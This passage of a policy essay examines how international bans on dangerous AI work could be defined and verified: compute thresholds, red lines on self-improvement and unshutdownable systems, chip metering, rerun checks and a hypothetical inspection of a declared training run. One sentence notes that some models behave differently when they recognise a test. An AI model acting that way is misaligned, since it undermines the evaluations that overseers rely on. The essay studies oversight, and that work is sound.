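A government that wants to forbid dangerous AI work has to describe the work clearly enough for an inspector to recognize it, and other governments have to let the inspector look. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two variables to try to explain why states have managed this for some technologies and not for others.

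Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far the two uses share a development path, how states deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. When distinguishability is low, states need more inspections. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspections are riskier for the inspected state because inspectors will see much more than what they came to check.

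| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for arms control (long-range missiles from 1970) | Modest prospects; states restrict inspections or rely on their own intelligence (warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects; states accept intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

Enrichment makes civilian and military uses of nuclear technology hard to tell apart, but states can tolerate inspectors because a tour of an enrichment plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone," where the uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much. Any sign of military use would be hidden in the software, which governments would not want to show rivals because so many other systems will depend on it.

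Vaynman and Volpe's nuclear rating concerns the production of fissile material, and they note that the civilian and military paths overlap only "until the final weaponization stage." Weaponization fits their scheme less well, because distinguishability combines whether two activities differ with whether an outsider can see the difference. Modeling a bomb on a computer is completely different from reactor work, but an outsider can hardly observe it.

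A technology's rating can also change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the United States wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. These differences were not introduced to help inspectors, but an AI agreement could require similar ones.

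### What the lists would forbid

A rule can apply to an activity (something people do, such as training a model), a capability (something a system can do) or a use (what someone does with the system). The table sorts the main items from recent proposals by these three types.

| Item | Kind | Ban or approval |
|---|---|---|
| Very large training runs | Activity, standing in for a capability | Ban |
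| Medium-sized training runs | Activity | Approval and monitoring |
| Better training methods for general models | Activity, defined by its effect on capability | Ban or monitoring, as officials decide |
| Training methods that evade monitoring | Activity | Ban or monitoring, as officials decide |
| Better AI chips | Activity | Ban or monitoring, as officials decide |
| Deploying systems that copy or improve themselves | Use, defined by a capability | Allowed with human authorization |
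| Systems that nobody can shut down | Capability | Ban |
| Releasing agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Use | Ban |
| Self-improving AI | Activity | Ban until safeguards exist |
| Superintelligence | Capability | Permanent ban |

The first five items come from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would be allowed without approval.

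The draft also restricts research, because better methods can make up for less computing power. An international office would classify each restricted topic as either prohibited or controlled, which means monitored. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general AI capabilities.

Operations are easy to define, but the ban on research is much vaguer because it covers work that "would materially advance toward" superintelligence, and researchers often cannot tell in advance how much a method will help. Requiring approval therefore seems more suitable than a ban for most of this research. Chip development is easier to regulate, since only a few companies can make advanced chips and inspectors could examine the finished product.

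The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026, but it doesn't name any. According to *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, the campaign behind it has given examples, three of which appear in the table. The item on self-improvement forbids deploying systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization." This wording would let an engineer at the company give the authorization, which is a much weaker requirement than approval by an outside body. A ban on systems that nobody can shut down could be absolute, since hardly anyone has a legitimate need for such a system.

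The World Economic Forum (2025) lists clarity and obvious unacceptability among the properties of an enforceable red line. Section T's ban on explosively driven neutron sources has both. Proposals to limit AI that automates AI research meet these criteria less easily, although campaigners now press hardest for such limits.

### Limits on self-improving AI

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. In September 2026, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit it until developers can do it safely. The signatories objected that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and asked for a common threshold that outsiders verify. The same month, Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reported that Ro Khanna, a US congressman, planned a bill with criminal penalties that would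 ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

A rule against AI self-improvement has to exempt ordinary engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, distinguishes open-ended self-improvement from "bounded self-refinement," in which a system improves its outputs or skills within a fixed setup. Bounded self-refinement during training is standard industrial practice, so a ban on any AI that improves itself would apply to much of the industry, including work that nobody considers dangerous.

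The survey classifies systems partly by who checks that a change is an improvement. This suggests a more practical rule, which would require a person to judge each change to the next model before the developer adopts it. Inspectors could check approval records for this, although a person who approves thousands of changes a day is not judging each one carefully.

Researchers doubt that a precise rule would capture the danger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites interviews with 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One of the 25 said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared explosion in AI ability. For example, a rule against AI writing training code without review is easy to check, but a company could obey it and still hand nearly all the thinking to AI.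 The paper proposes independent audits instead. Developers that failed an audit would have to fix the problem and have the fix verified before resuming.

### What computing records show

Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a small number of factories. This makes computing power the closest equivalent in AI to fissile material. Inspectors can locate chips, meter their use and compare the total with what the owner declared.

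Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip. They calculate that 16 of these chips would need 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold. The upper threshold is 100 times higher:

7.3 × 100 = 730 days

An unmonitored group could therefore do a small run in a week, but would need about two years to do one large enough to be banned.

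The total number of operations does not show what a run was for, since the same number could produce a medical model or a hacking model. Sensors can do somewhat better, because training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model) does. An agreement could require slow cables in some data centers, so that their chips could run models but hardly train them, which would create a visible difference where none existed, as the missile silos did.

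*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible checks into those on the chip, those outside it and those that rely on personnel. Chips could issue certificates of the work they had done. Outside the chip, inspectors could tap the network, measure power or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matched.

Rerunning a small part can be enough to catch a large deception. Suppose that a company divides a run into segments and lies about 40 of them, and that each segment has an independent 5 percent chance of a rerun. The chance that inspectors miss all 40 is:

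0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13

Reruns would catch the company 87 percent of the time, if rerunning a false segment always exposed it. But a successful rerun confirms only that the company ran the code it declared, and the company could still have given false reasons for running it.

### Checks that could show purpose

The most recent broad review of checks on AI research is by one of the draft treaty's authors. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms, a few of which are preventive measures and not really checks. (For the technical side of monitoring chips, Scher refers readers to Baker and colleagues and to a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, among others.)

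Software could classify workloads by their power draw, memory use and customer. This may separate training from inference, but Scher expects most realistic definitions of forbidden research to be harder to recognize. Searching a company's code, experiment logs and documents would reveal more. An AI reviewer could do this and report only possible violations to the inspectors. This would ease the secrecy problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because foreign inspectors would not see the code. The inspectors would still need proof that the reviewer had seen everything and that nobody had tricked it.

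Training data and tests are more closely tied to a developer's purpose, since developers choose data to teach particular skills and run tests to check whether the model learned them. Scher suggests that an agreement could limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. However, methods for proving which data went into a model are not yet ready for use. Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test, which makes a low score less reliable evidence that a model lacks the skill.

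Inspectors could learn what a project is for by interviewing researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants, or by stationing auditors inside companies. Governments could also reward whistleblowers. A US program for financial whistleblowers pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But interviews can mislead inspectors if managers have hidden a project's purpose from staff, as Stein suspected happened in Iran's program.

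These methods work much better on companies that have declared themselves than on secret projects. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required fewer than eight H100 chips, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want more chips, and inspectors might notice it then.

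### A declared training run

Suppose an agreement adopts the draft treaty's thresholds and Scher's limit on code. A company declares a training run of 6 × 10²² operations, which needs approval, and says the model will answer hospital staff's questions about patient records.

Inspectors check the computing records first. Their meters show that the chips performed 9 × 10²² operations, a third of which the company did not declare. The company says it had several failed starts, which are common in AI training, and the crashes appear in the logs. The run was still below the ban's threshold, and nothing so far contradicts the hospital story.

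Inspectors then look into ownership. A hospital group signed a contract before the run began, which supports the company's account. But the chips belong to a parent company that used to build leading general models. This resembles the question of who owned Iran's Gchine mine. Here, the ownership is weak evidence against the company's account, because people who stop building general models need other work.

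The data are more worrying. Code makes up 12 percent of the training text. The company answers that hospital databases run on code, so the inspectors sort it. Database code accounts for 3 percentage points and software for training AI models for the other 9. The explanation therefore covers only:

3/12 = 25 percent

of the code.

The company tested the model on hospital questions 4 times and on AI research tasks 60 times. It says the agreement requires it to show that the model is bad at AI research. This is a good explanation, and the number of tests alone does not disprove it, since a cautious company might test often.

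The engineers' actions after each test are more informative. A company worried about the limit would remove code or stop the run when the score rose. The records show that these engineers added more AI software to the data whenever the score failed to rise, so they were using the test as a target. In separate interviews, two engineers say they knew nothing about any hospital, although that could also be true of engineers on an honest project.

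If the company claims that someone forged the records, the inspectors need a copy that nobody could have changed later. Scher mentions one possibility, a ledger in which the company cryptographically signs each version of its code when it produces it. The IAEA had nothing like this for the alleged studies documents.

As under Section T, the inspectors may not have to determine purpose, because the company exceeded the limit on code without permission. Purpose would still matter for the punishment and whether other governments should worry about what else the parent company is doing.

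### Whether a list would hold

The case for a list rests partly on requiring approval in advance. Scher argues that if developers have to register their research plans, an unregistered project is itself a flagrant violation, and a company cannot claim it misunderstood the rules. The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Most of them would probably obey a law, and investors would avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

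A list of prohibited activities would also preserve more of what people want from AI than a ban on large training runs. The draft treaty's ban would have prohibited OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the limit. Even OpenAI's worst-case version of that model stayed below the company's "High" level of risk.

Those who want to limit general capability reply that a list of forbidden activities would miss most of the danger. If specialized training usually adds as little as it did to gpt-oss, banning it would not prevent much. An outright limit is also simpler. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed one, and Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes US legislation that would ban superintelligence permanently. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic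 of Finland, 2026), which more than twenty leaders and ministers signed, contains no such list. It asks governments to consider an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

Vaynman and Volpe recommend almost the opposite. Because AI is in the dead zone, they want states to regulate behavior, such as attacks on other countries' networks, and leave the technology alone. They concede that governments could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but Scher and colleagues would not accept it for superintelligence, because they expect the damage to be irreversible. Much of the disagreement over lists therefore depends on which danger a government has in mind.

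I find the argument for a general limit stronger for the most extreme risks, but a limit cannot do without a list.

 Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, the ability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take only:

10²⁴ / 3⁴ = 1.2 × 10²²

That is barely above the level at which monitoring begins. To keep the limit meaningful, governments would have to slow research into better methods, and they would again face the problem of defining and detecting forbidden research.

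Limits on training also assume that existing models cannot do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote that this still seemed true in August 2025. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying in 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry." If so, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask existing models to do. Scher points out that inference needs relatively few chips, so monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all chips.
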